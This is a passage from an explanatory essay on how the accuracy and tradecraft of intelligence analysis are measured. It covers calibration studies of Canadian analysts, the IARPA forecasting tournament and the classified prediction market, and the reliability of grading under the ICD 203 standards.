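Other people who work in national security have the opposite fault. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the Dartmouth political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), when the officials thought a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 60% of the time. That works out to a Brier score of 0.33 on those statements, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

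These results don't contradict the Canadian ones. Friedman's officials were answering a survey, while a Canadian forecast had gone through a manager and often colleagues before anyone recorded it. Good calibration may depend more on how an office works than on the people in it. It may also be fairly easy to improve, since two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' calibration.

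### Whether the questions were easy

The score of 0.074 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Mandel and Barnes compared their analysts with the political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best of whom had explained only about 20% of the variance. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, objected that the two groups had faced very different tasks. The earlier experts forecast anonymously and often looked five years ahead or more, while the Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 96% of which covered less than a year. The best teams in a government-sponsored forecasting tournament with similarly short horizons had scored about as well as the Canadians.

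Tetlock and Mellers compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly varies, and in St. Louis, where it varies a lot. The attack-warning case has the same problem. The invented agency's raw score of 0.0675 is slightly better than Canada's 0.074, but attacks in its case are rare enough that the rival who knows nothing gets 0.09. The agency's score is a quarter lower than that rival's, while the Canadians' score is more than two-thirds lower than that of their own know-nothing rival.

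Comparing each score with its own baseline helps, but easy questions can still produce good results. If half the questions asked whether the sun will rise tomorrow and half asked whether it will rise in the west, the variance in outcomes would be as high as possible, yet anyone could predict them all. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, so either the analysts were very good or many of the questions were nearly as easy as these. Experts rated 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but they did so after the fact, when hindsight makes many things look easier than they were. Tetlock and Mellers also ask what standard "harder" refers to.

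Mandel and Barnes tried to answer the charge in a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They extracted 3,622 forecasts and were able to score 2,013. The results were much like the earlier ones, with very good calibration and discrimination, and underconfidence. The analysts did just as well on the key judgments, the ones a report puts first, though they should have done worse on these if easy topics explained their success. They also didn't discriminate best where they were most certain. This is decent evidence that they weren't simply padding their reports with obvious forecasts. The study can't show how well anyone else would have done, which would require rival forecasters to answer the same questions.

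Tetlock and Mellers raise a different objection that also applies to their own work. The Brier score treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. An analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III could still rank first.

### What vague wording does to the count

The study scored 1,514 forecasts, only 39% of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports. A quarter of the judgments explained events rather than forecasting them. Another 15% were conditional forecasts, the closest to what Kendall wanted, but the study scored none of those. It excluded most of the other unscored judgments because of their wording.

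A forecast can be vague about the probability or about the event. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which the analysts considered too imprecise to turn into a number. If an analyst writes that a coup could happen, no outcome can prove her wrong. Of the forecasts that had numbers, about 20% described the event too loosely for an expert to say whether it had occurred. Mandel and Barnes tested whether leaving these cases out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. Giving partial scores for unclear outcomes raised the average score to 0.090, and treating "could" and "might" as 50% raised it to 0.097, both still good. In the follow-up, they had only verbal probabilities to work with and could not code 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts.

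American reviewers had similar trouble. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence normally grades accuracy only on request. Riehle describes one such review, a declassified 2016 report on the Office of Naval Intelligence. It found that 87% of judgments about the future from the intelligence agencies as a whole "tested accurate", against only about 56% for the Navy's products. It also classed 45% of all judgments as unclear, and Riehle doesn't explain how the reviewers treated these. If they counted an unclear judgment as failing the test, the Navy's low figure could reflect unclear writing as much as poor analysis. The 31-point gap is weak evidence that naval analysts are worse forecasters, because we don't know how hard each group's questions were.

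### Words and numbers

Vague words can also mislead the customer. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable odds.

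In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measure how much information is lost when forecasts are expressed in the terms analysts commonly use. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made in a tournament and rounded them to match those terms. The phrase "we assess" reveals only that the analyst thinks something is more likely than not, so they rounded each forecast to the middle of the upper or lower half of the scale. For low, moderate and high confidence, they divided the scale into thirds. They also tried the official US vocabulary, which has seven steps from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

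On average, rounding to halves made Brier scores 31% worse, rounding to thirds made them 12% worse, and using the official words made them 0.7% worse. The scores of the best forecasters, the top 2% each year, worsened far more, by an average of 562%, 236% and 6%. These percentages are large partly because those forecasters' scores were so close to zero to begin with, but even their median increases of 142%, 55% and 2% were larger than the overall averages.

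Applying the same rounding to the attack-warning case shows where the information goes:

| How the agency reports | 40% becomes | 2.5% becomes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 40% | 2.5% | 0.0675 |
| Official words | 32.5% | 3% | 0.0686 |
| Three confidence levels | 50% | 16.7% | 0.0856 |
| "We assess" | 25% | 25% | 0.1125 |

In the last row, the agency describes an attack as unlikely in both reports. Its reports no longer distinguish the two situations, and it now scores worse than the rival who always says 10%.

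Mark Lowenthal has argued against expressing probabilities as numbers because they suggest a precision analysts don't have. He asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. Friedman and colleagues found that the top forecasters could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, so the difference between 60% and 70% in their forecasts was usually meaningful, though the difference between 61% and 62% probably wasn't. Numeracy and education made little difference to how finely people could divide the scale, but an hour of training in probability helped.

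Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers that people had already chosen rather than asking anyone to forecast in words, and the average forecast was for only 76 days ahead. When ordinary forecasters gave estimates at the extremes of the scale, rounding to seven equal steps even improved accuracy slightly in the median case, presumably because it reduced some overconfidence. The 0.7% alone would be a fairly weak case for using numbers instead of the official words.

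But that figure assumes readers give each word its official meaning. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reexamined the Canadian data and found that accuracy falls substantially when readers rely on their own interpretations. On the official American scale, "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, so it is the correct word for the agency's 40% warning. A minister who takes it to mean 10% would leave the border as it is, although he should reinforce it at 40%.

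## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets inside the US intelligence community

The Canadian studies had no rival forecasters to compare the analysts with. A fair comparison requires everyone to give numerical forecasts on the same questions, and those questions must eventually have answers that everyone can agree on. Between 2010 and 2020, the US intelligence agencies paid for two large systems of this kind, a forecasting tournament that recruited amateurs and a prediction market for their own staff.

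### From many opinions to one probability

In a forecasting tournament, teams compete to give the most accurate probabilities on a shared list of questions. A team can get its probabilities from a prediction poll, in which each member enters a probability and updates it when there is news. Software then averages the latest forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a coup at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the third counts double because of a strong record. The weighted average is 72.5%.

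Many algorithms then "extremize" the average, pushing it toward 0 or 100%, because forecasters often hold different pieces of the evidence. If two people start from even odds and each finds a separate clue that justifies 70%, someone with both clues should be at about 84%. One common method raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, the 72.5% becomes 81%.

Extremizing, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, can move a forecast in the wrong direction when the event is rare. In the attack-warning case, attacks follow only 10% of the time. If two unrelated clues would each justify a forecast of 40%, together they justify 80%, but extremizing would lower the forecast below 40%.

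A prediction market gets its probability from trading. Stratman, Patel and Scannell (2023), in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, describe the usual design, in which a share pays out in full if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the payout is 100 points and the price is 40, the market's probability is 40%. A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 20 points per share, so she buys, which raises the price. Traders who think the price is too high sell. The price settles when nobody wants to push it further.

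Inside an agency there may be nobody to trade with, so software can take the other side of every trade. The agencies' market used a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule:

price = 100 / (1 + e^(−x/b))

Here x is the number of shares sold in the event minus the number sold against it, and b sets how far each trade moves the price. If b is 100, moving the price from 40 to 60 takes about 81 shares and costs about 4,055 points. If the chance is 60%, those shares are worth about 4,865 points on average, a profit of 810. Moving the price to 70 would cut the expected profit to about 590, so the trader does best by stopping at the probability she believes.

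*Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, compared markets with polls of forecasters working in teams and found them statistically tied. The choice of forecasters mattered much more than the choice of system, with small crowds of elite forecasters beating larger crowds of less accurate ones under both.

### The tournament and the classified market

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency announced the US government's first attempt at a prediction market, the Policy Analysis Market. It cancelled the market a day later after a public outcry, as Mandel (2019) recalls in *Too soon to tell*.

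In 2010, IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and the ODNI office responsible for analytic standards opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) recount its history in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Over the market's life, about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

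IARPA's tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program. IARPA chose five university and industry teams, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, describes the rules. The intelligence agencies picked more than 200 questions, on subjects from the price of oil to clashes between China and Japan. IARPA calculated each team's Brier scores across the life of each question, so a team scored better if it moved toward the right answer early.

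The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Its best algorithms gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's claim to have beaten the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

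The project trained volunteers to use base rates and avoid common biases, put some of them in teams, and gave more weight to those who forecast well. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and had them work together.

### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The Institute for Progress's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* calls this an unsourced leak. People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. Ignatius can't have drawn much on that paper's data, because fewer than a fifth of its 139 questions had closed when his column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris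 and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

Goldstein's team compared forecasts on questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. The classified market's average Brier score was 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores.

That large gap is between a market in which analysts traded and an algorithm, called "all surveys logit", that combined amateurs' answers to a poll. It doesn't show how a typical amateur compares with a typical analyst. The algorithm took the latest forecasts from selected people, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and extremized the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

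The consultancy Arb highlighted the same study's comparisons of less processed forecasts in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). Amateurs trading in their own market did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and the simple average of the amateurs' poll forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% therefore probably came from the algorithm. Nobody ran it on the analysts' forecasts, so we don't know how much it would have helped them.

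The comparison also included no separate results for superforecasters, because the poll mixed them with ordinary volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say their company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. The following year, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the algorithm, but that market was never compared with the analysts' market.

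Two details may have made the gap look larger than it was. Goldstein's team picked the winning algorithm after seeing how about twenty methods had done, although several others came within 2% of it. The scoring rule was also flawed because it averaged each question's score over the days the question was open, so a single day's forecast counted for more if the question closed early. On questions such as whether a leader would fall by December, a forecaster could gain by giving a higher probability than she believed. The project rewarded its poll forecasters under this rule, while traders in the two markets had no such incentive to exaggerate.

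Even the tie between the two markets is surprising, since the amateurs had no access to classified information. But it may be weak evidence of how well experts forecast on their own subjects. Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting policy, pointed out in a comment on Arb's review that users of the intelligence community's market could choose any question. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might therefore have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

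### Written reports against the market

Customers normally get finished analysis, with forecasts mostly in words, rather than the prices from an analysts' market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried to compare the two directly. They drew 99 event forecasts from 41 reports dated 2012 to 2014, each written jointly by experts from several agencies. They turned 71 of the forecasts into precise questions and kept the other 28 closer to the reports' wording. The market's administrators then posted all 99 on the market.

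The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts who didn't use the market inferred them. Each analyst first gave their own probability for the event, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. They then estimated the implied probability again in light of events since publication, and finally updated their own probability. Between one and four analysts answered each question. Stastny and Lehner compared the analysts' answers with the market's price on the same day.

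The table combines Stastny and Lehner's average errors with Brier scores that Mandel later calculated from their data. Each error is the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Forecast | Average error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' own, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Implied by the report | 0.416 | 0.252 |
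| Implied by the report plus later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, after reading | – | 0.150 |

The market was clearly more accurate than the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports. Its traders also had newer information, since the questions were posted at least 13 days after the reports were published, and usually more than a month after. But the market's lead was largest (0.170) on questions posted within 35 days of publication and almost disappeared (0.017) on those posted after more than 50 days. If newer information had been the main advantage, the lead should have grown with the delay.

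Neither the reports nor the market did well by an absolute standard. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. When the reports implied a chance of around 70%, the event happened a third of the time. When the market gave a similar chance, it happened 27% of the time. Someone who gave every event an 18% chance would have had an average error of 0.298, slightly lower than the market's. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but the probabilities from both the reports and the market implied that far more events would happen than did.

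Mandel disputed the main finding. The readers' own forecasts had Brier scores about as good as the market's before they read the reports and marginally better afterward, though the difference (p = 0.087) could easily be due to chance. Each reader worked alone. Their scores got worse only when they had to say what a report implied.

He also doubted that the readers had set their own opinions aside. Their personal forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the forecasts they inferred from the reports, and the readers who were best at forecasting also inferred the most accurate forecasts. In his view, Stastny and Lehner had in effect compared the market with five analysts who weren't in it.

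We'd expect some of that correlation even from honest readings, because a well-informed reader and a well-informed report should often agree. Stastny and Lehner tested more directly whether readers who thought an event more likely than colleagues' readings of the report implied also inferred a higher probability from the report than those colleagues did. Personal opinion and reading leaned in the same direction 61% of the time, against 50% by chance, which suggests that opinion had a real but modest influence. The low agreement among readers is a bigger problem. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more.

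This makes the reports' score an unreliable measure of what the analysts who wrote them believed. It is also a serious criticism of the reports, because customers read the same text with less experience of interpreting it. The study therefore supports the claim that the market gave customers better probabilities than they could get from the reports, but it doesn't show that crowds forecast better than the experts who wrote them.

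Even if the market had clearly outperformed the analysts, that wouldn't have shown that the crowd was the reason. Mandel notes that traders chose their questions, decided when to forecast, and got clear feedback. Analysts usually have to answer assigned questions by a deadline, and they face more pressure to defend their answers. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts using their normal methods, with some analysts stating probabilities as numbers and others using the official words.

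### What became of the market

No office took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council took it over and then returned it to IARPA, which decided that running a finished system wasn't its job. Funding ran out in 2020. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that finished analyses had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. The tournament's training materials did circulate among analysts, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in finished reports.

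Its American successors were mainly public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a public platform called Foretell. In 2022 this became INFER at the University of Maryland, with seed money from the foundation Open Philanthropy and a plan to add classified sites later. According to RAND (2024), the research institute took part from February 2024 and relaunched the platform that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, hoping to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on US policy questions.

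The initiative was short-lived. In December 2025 its Christopher Dictus was still teaching officials how to use crowd forecasts, in a session the OECD lists as *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight* (Dictus, 2025). The program has since ended, and RAND keeps its website only as a read-only archive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* has urged ODNI to resume work on crowd forecasting as a complement to ordinary analysis. In May 2026 Dictus and two RAND colleagues instead argued for combining forecasting with the structured techniques analysts already use, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026).

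Britain's government opened its own internal platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Perry World House (2022), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, later considered it as a possible model for the United States.

### Why analysts made so little use of it

Security is an obvious possible explanation, because a market works best when many people trade freely, while agencies restrict who may see each secret. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds the two very hard to reconcile. The Lowy Institute's *Wanna bet* argues the opposite, that a trader can show confidence by the size of a bet without revealing the information behind it. That is true of a single bet, but a sudden price jump might still show everyone on the network that somebody had learned something.

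Secrecy probably made the market thinner and less accurate, but it doesn't explain why analysts ignored the results. Despite the secrecy, the agencies ran a classified market with thousands of users for ten years. Analysts also didn't cite prediction polls, which needed no secrets.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 people who had produced or used intelligence how new forecasting programs could get past the research stage, then sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Fifteen people pointed to bureaucratic politics, fourteen to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and twelve to ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned distrust of unfamiliar methods. With so few people, the order of the top three means little. Most participants also came from the researchers' contacts in the forecasting world, and may have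 been more inclined to blame the bureaucracy than the programs.

The complaints about bureaucracy were partly about incentives. No office had the job of putting forecasts into reports, and analysts gained nothing by citing them. Many interviewees thought a single powerful sponsor could change this. One suggested putting some crowd forecasts in the president's daily brief, so that other offices would want the same exposure. When asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, 60% said yes, but others expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality.

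Other interviewees thought the platforms threatened analysts' standing. A market counts a junior analyst's bet the same as a senior one's, and it keeps a record of who was wrong. One interviewee could see why middle managers would be "very apprehensive" about such records. Similarly, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that, in their experience, many people in the agencies resist scientific measurement of accuracy and would rather have reviewers critique the analysis.

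But some analysts didn't see the point. One had assumed the market's users were "people who were bored" and had no real job. Stratman and colleagues, who work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, say that recruiting and keeping forecasters has been the greatest difficulty with every platform they have fielded or evaluated.

### Questions that resolve and questions that matter

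One interviewee complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most major decisions don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. Whether that difference matters to a decision depends on the cost of acting, which a Brier score doesn't take into account. If reinforcing the border in the attack-warning case cost 30, the government should reinforce at 40% but not at 20%. If it cost 10, the government should reinforce at either figure, and the extra accuracy wouldn't affect the decision.

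The more serious complaint is that the questions can miss what the reports warn about. Stastny and Lehner give an invented example modeled on the real reports, in which analysts warn that a country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence over the next year, and that one group may confront another's militia. The market's question is whether fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people, including at least 10 on each side, within a single week before January 1. That question can be resolved, but if 60 people die every week for six months, the answer is no, and a forecaster who had said 5% gets an excellent score despite the widespread violence.

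Precise wording may matter less than this suggests. Administrators also resolved all 28 of the looser questions, using their discretion, and the market's lead on them was about the same as on the precise ones. Agencies could therefore score somewhat broader questions if they trusted someone to judge the answers. They could also ask several narrow questions about one broad subject, but someone would still have to decide what the answers together implied about the subject, and scores on the narrow questions would not test that decision.

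Such scores can't measure other parts of an analyst's work. A question about the next twenty years can't be resolved soon, and one about a leader's motives may never be. Kendall's contingent predictions are as hard to score in tournaments and markets as elsewhere, though IARPA later started a program on forecasting counterfactuals, or what would have happened otherwise.

Explanations also go unscored, although Stastny and Lehner found a hint of their value. In 37 cases, a reader's forecast moved away from the probability they thought the report implied. One reader, for example, started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and dropped to 25%. The new forecast was more accurate than the old one in 32 of the 37 cases. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that a report can contain good facts and reasoning even when its forecast scores badly.

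Finally, a tournament covers only the questions somebody chooses to ask. If nobody had thought to ask about Berlin in 1948, forecasters in a tournament would have missed the blockade as completely as the British committee did, and their scores would not have suffered.

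## Tradecraft: grading how an analysis was reasoned and written

US agencies do grade the explanations that tournaments and markets leave unscored, using the tradecraft standards in ICD 203.

### Where the standards came from

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence, was also a response to the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. It required the new director to make someone responsible for checking finished analysis. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) quotes the five things Congress wanted checked: whether analysts use all available sources, describe how reliable those sources are, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from their own assumptions, and include alternative analyses where appropriate.

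Thomas Fingar, the analyst Madeleine Albright had pressed for advice, became ODNI's first head of analysis and supervised the work of turning this list into ICD 203, issued in June 2007. The CIA had a Product Evaluation Staff as early as the 1980s, as Riehle notes, but now every agency had to grade its work against the same list.

The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also requires analysis to meet nine tradecraft standards. The table paraphrases them and shows what a grader would look for in the attack-warning report.

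| What the standard asks of analysts | What a grader looks for in the attack warning |
|---|---|
| Describe how good the sources and methods are | Whether the warning relies on satellite photographs, intercepted calls or one unchecked informant, and whether the report admits it |
| Express and explain uncertainty | A likelihood in the official vocabulary ("unlikely" for 40%), the analysts' confidence in their evidence, and what would change their minds |
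| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | A clear line between "three brigades have moved to the border" and "the neighbor means to use them" |
| Consider alternatives | The possibility that the troops are on exercise or bluffing |
| Be relevant to the customer and address implications | What an attack would mean for the government, and how soon it would have to act |
| Argue clearly and logically | The main message first, then the evidence for and against it |
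| Explain changes from earlier analysis | Why last quarter's 2.5% has become 40% |
| Make accurate judgments | A definite call on a definite event, such as an attack within 90 days, rather than "tensions may rise" |
| Use visuals where they help | A map of the troop positions |

None of these grades, including the one for accuracy, depends on whether the neighbor attacks. Under the directive, analysts should make the most accurate judgments possible from the information available, and should not avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong.

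### How a report gets its grade

Each year, ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group grades a random sample of reports from across the agencies, using a rubric called the Rating Scale, which does not appear to be public. Tim van Gelder, who belongs to a research group that has studied the rubric, writes that it runs to 26 pages, about two for each standard. Two graders separately score each report on every standard, from 0 for poor to 3 for excellent, and explain their scores in writing. They then meet to agree on a score, and a third grader reviews the result.

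Suppose the attack-warning report mentions in one sentence that the troops may be on exercise. One grader gives it a 2 for alternatives because it raises that possibility. The other gives it a 1 because it doesn't weigh the evidence for an exercise or explain how to tell an exercise from preparations for an invasion. They talk it over, settle on a 1 and write down why, and the third grader checks their reasoning.

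According to Riehle, the central graders leave out the accuracy standard. The Rating Scale gives this standard labels instead of numbers. The labels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how analysts stated a judgment rather than whether it was right.

ODNI summarizes the findings for Congress and uses them to recommend training. Each agency also runs its own version. The Defense Intelligence Agency's board picks reports at random every six months and has two analysts from another division grade each one. The board publishes scores only in aggregate, so they show where training is needed without singling anyone out. Some programs have achieved much less. When Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis for the Defense Department in 2011, he found a program that produced little usable data. He revived it and trained its graders, but it didn't last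 long after he left.

### Whether graders agree

A useful grade has to be reliable, meaning that different graders give similar scores to the same report, and valid, meaning that the score measures what it is supposed to measure. If every grader rewarded only neat headings, the scores would be reliable but not valid.

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested reliability with 15 graders who had experience marking essays and who held, or were studying for, research degrees in the humanities. After two hours of training, each graded the same 64 reports, which answered invented intelligence problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. The graders used eight of the nine standards, omitting the one on changes from earlier analysis because there was no earlier analysis.

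The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which for one grader is roughly

agreement = V / (V + E)

where V is the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports, and E is the variation that comes from the graders and from chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. The result for a single grader was 0.37. In other words, nearly two-thirds of the variation in individual scores had little to do with which report the grader was reading.

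If several people grade each report independently and someone averages their scores, much of the disagreement cancels out. With k graders the formula becomes

agreement = V / (V + E/k)

Starting from 0.37, this predicts 0.63 for three graders and 0.90 for fifteen. The study found 0.61 and 0.90. The 0.90 means that another fifteen similar graders would have produced nearly the same averages. It doesn't show that the fifteen agreed with one another, because averaging their grades did not reduce their disagreement.

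The official procedure also uses three people, but they discuss the report instead of averaging independent scores. Discussion might correct a careless grade or let the most confident grader sway the others. Marcoci and colleagues left that question for later research. They also couldn't say whether experienced graders would do better on real reports, which are harder to judge.

Dropping the standard on visuals raised agreement among three graders from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of graders would have. This effect may be specific to the invented problems, which probably gave writers little reason to draw a map. Visuals might be easier to grade in an analysis of satellite photographs.

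Training seems to help graders agree. In the first of their 2018 experiments, Marcoci and colleagues gave 41 postgraduate students half an hour to read the rubric and then had three students grade each report. Agreement was 0.29. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups working out how to grade a practice report, and agreement was 0.61.

The improvement is uncertain. The second figure comes from only ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had also picked the reports that produced the least agreement the first time, and unusually low agreement tends to rise on a second try anyway. The students who graded each report had just trained together, and groups that trained separately might have interpreted the rubric differently from one another.

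Mark Lowenthal and others have long complained that the standards are mostly common sense. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that, if they were, untrained people in the first experiment should have found them easier to apply consistently. This only partly answers the complaint, because people can agree that an argument should be logical and still disagree about whether a particular argument is.

### Whether the grades measure good reasoning

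To test validity, the 2018 experiments compared the students' scores with ratings by experts who knew the problems well. These experts were on the team developing the online platform where the reports were written. They rated the quality of each report's reasoning from 0 to 100 without using the rubric. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.29 without training and 0.61 with it.

This is decent evidence that trained graders using the rubric can recognize much of what careful readers consider good reasoning. But the experts rated reports from their own team, so their ratings were hardly an independent gold standard. Van Gelder points out that no gold standard exists for real intelligence reports.

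In the 2019 study, grades on the accuracy standard correlated at only 0.19 with grades on the rest of the rubric. The figure for visuals was 0.09, and the other six standards ranged from 0.38 to 0.53. The graders labelled accuracy "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", so the low correlation for accuracy probably means that reports with good sourcing and logic didn't always state their judgments plainly, and it doesn't show whether good method leads to correct answers.

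The weak correlations are a reason to be careful about adding the grades together. The eight standards graded with numbers have a maximum total of 24. A report with a hopeless argument but full marks otherwise would score 21, the same as a report whose only flaw was the lack of a useful chart. Mark Burgman, one of Marcoci's co-authors, has suggested using rules instead, so that only a report with excellent logic could be rated excellent overall. But someone has to choose the rules, and that choice affects reliability. When the 2018 team tried a system that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication, agreement among the untrained students fell from 0.29 to zero.

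Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI calculates totals. ODNI could avoid the problem by reporting a separate grade for each standard, though he suspects managers would be tempted to combine them into one number.

### Box-ticking, creativity and rigor

Van Gelder worries that graders, especially tired or bored ones, will tick boxes. To judge whether a report properly separates assumptions from evidence, a grader has to work out what the assumptions are, which can be nearly as hard as writing the report. Checking for a paragraph labeled "assumptions" is much easier. The graders in the 2019 study had the same concern. One said the rubric "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", and another complained that a report could score highly without addressing the question.

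Riehle treats this mainly as a problem with how people do the reviews, which training can reduce but not eliminate. That seems to understate the rubric's own faults, since the people complaining had received two hours of training and practiced on sample reports. Van Gelder suggests starting each report at full marks and deducting points for specific faults. This would save an expert a lot of work but give writers less feedback on what they did well.

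Box-ticking also makes it hard to interpret a rise in grades. Robert Cardillo, then in charge of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in 2010 that its reports were steadily improving against the standards. The analysts may have been reasoning better, or they may have learned what graders look for.

Josh Kerbel, who with Olcott urged analysts to talk more with their clients, fears that the standards will become "the be-all, end-all" of quality, as Riehle recounts. Analysts now have more information than they can absorb, and in the systems they study, the connections matter at least as much as the parts. Kerbel thinks this calls for creativity, which by one definition means breaking rules.

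The directive allows creativity. It asks analysts to imagine possible futures and make difficult judgments, and it lets agencies adapt the standards to their missions. The grading may be more of a problem. In the 2019 study, graders said that a report which gave a probability and explained it badly could score lower than one which didn't explain it at all. An analyst who noticed this would have a reason to attempt less. But analysts have little reason to write for the graders if their agency reports scores only in aggregate. A fair test of Kerbel's claim would compare what analysts write with and without the standards, which neither of the Marcoci studies did.

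Thorburn and colleagues, whose work Riehle also summarizes, object that ICD 203 grades don't measure rigor, which they define as a combination of logicality, objectivity, thoroughness, stringency and acuity. The rubric covers logic reasonably well, but thoroughness is much harder to see in a finished text. Suppose the analysts in the attack-warning case never opened a file of intercepted calls that pointed to an exercise. Graders who didn't go through the underlying material themselves could still give the report full marks for describing its sources.

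The criticism is fair because the directive names rigor as one of its aims. But Thorburn and colleagues think no good measure of rigor exists yet, so their argument supports developing one. In the meantime, agencies can still use the grades to find reports whose writers hid weak sources or ignored alternatives.

Expertise is hard to grade for a similar reason. Mattis (2016), in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, accepts that analysis needs a few basic standards but argues that method can't replace knowledge of the subject. To interpret the neighbor's call-up of its reserves, an analyst has to know how often the neighbor does this and why. The Defense Intelligence Agency's graders come from other divisions and may not know either. They can check that the analyst explained the interpretation, but they could easily miss that it is wrong.

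### The standards and their overseers since 2025

The official page *IC Analytic Standards* dates the latest revision of ICD 203 to June 2023. The amendments to the 2015 text left the nine standards unchanged. They required annual training for analysts and strengthened the position of the Analytic Ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias, politicization and poor tradecraft.

Congress has since added more oversight through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity. The act also makes ICD 203 training a stand-alone course that covers how to report problems, and calls for a list of every product reported to the Ombuds or a similar official.

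ODNI, the office responsible for the central grading, has shrunk. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) put its staff at slightly under 2,000 when the Trump administration began and about 1,500 by August 2025, with more cuts to come. These figures cover all of ODNI, so they don't show how many graders it lost. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (October 2026) reported that Trent Maul, who oversees analysis at ODNI, was gaining responsibilities in a reorganization.

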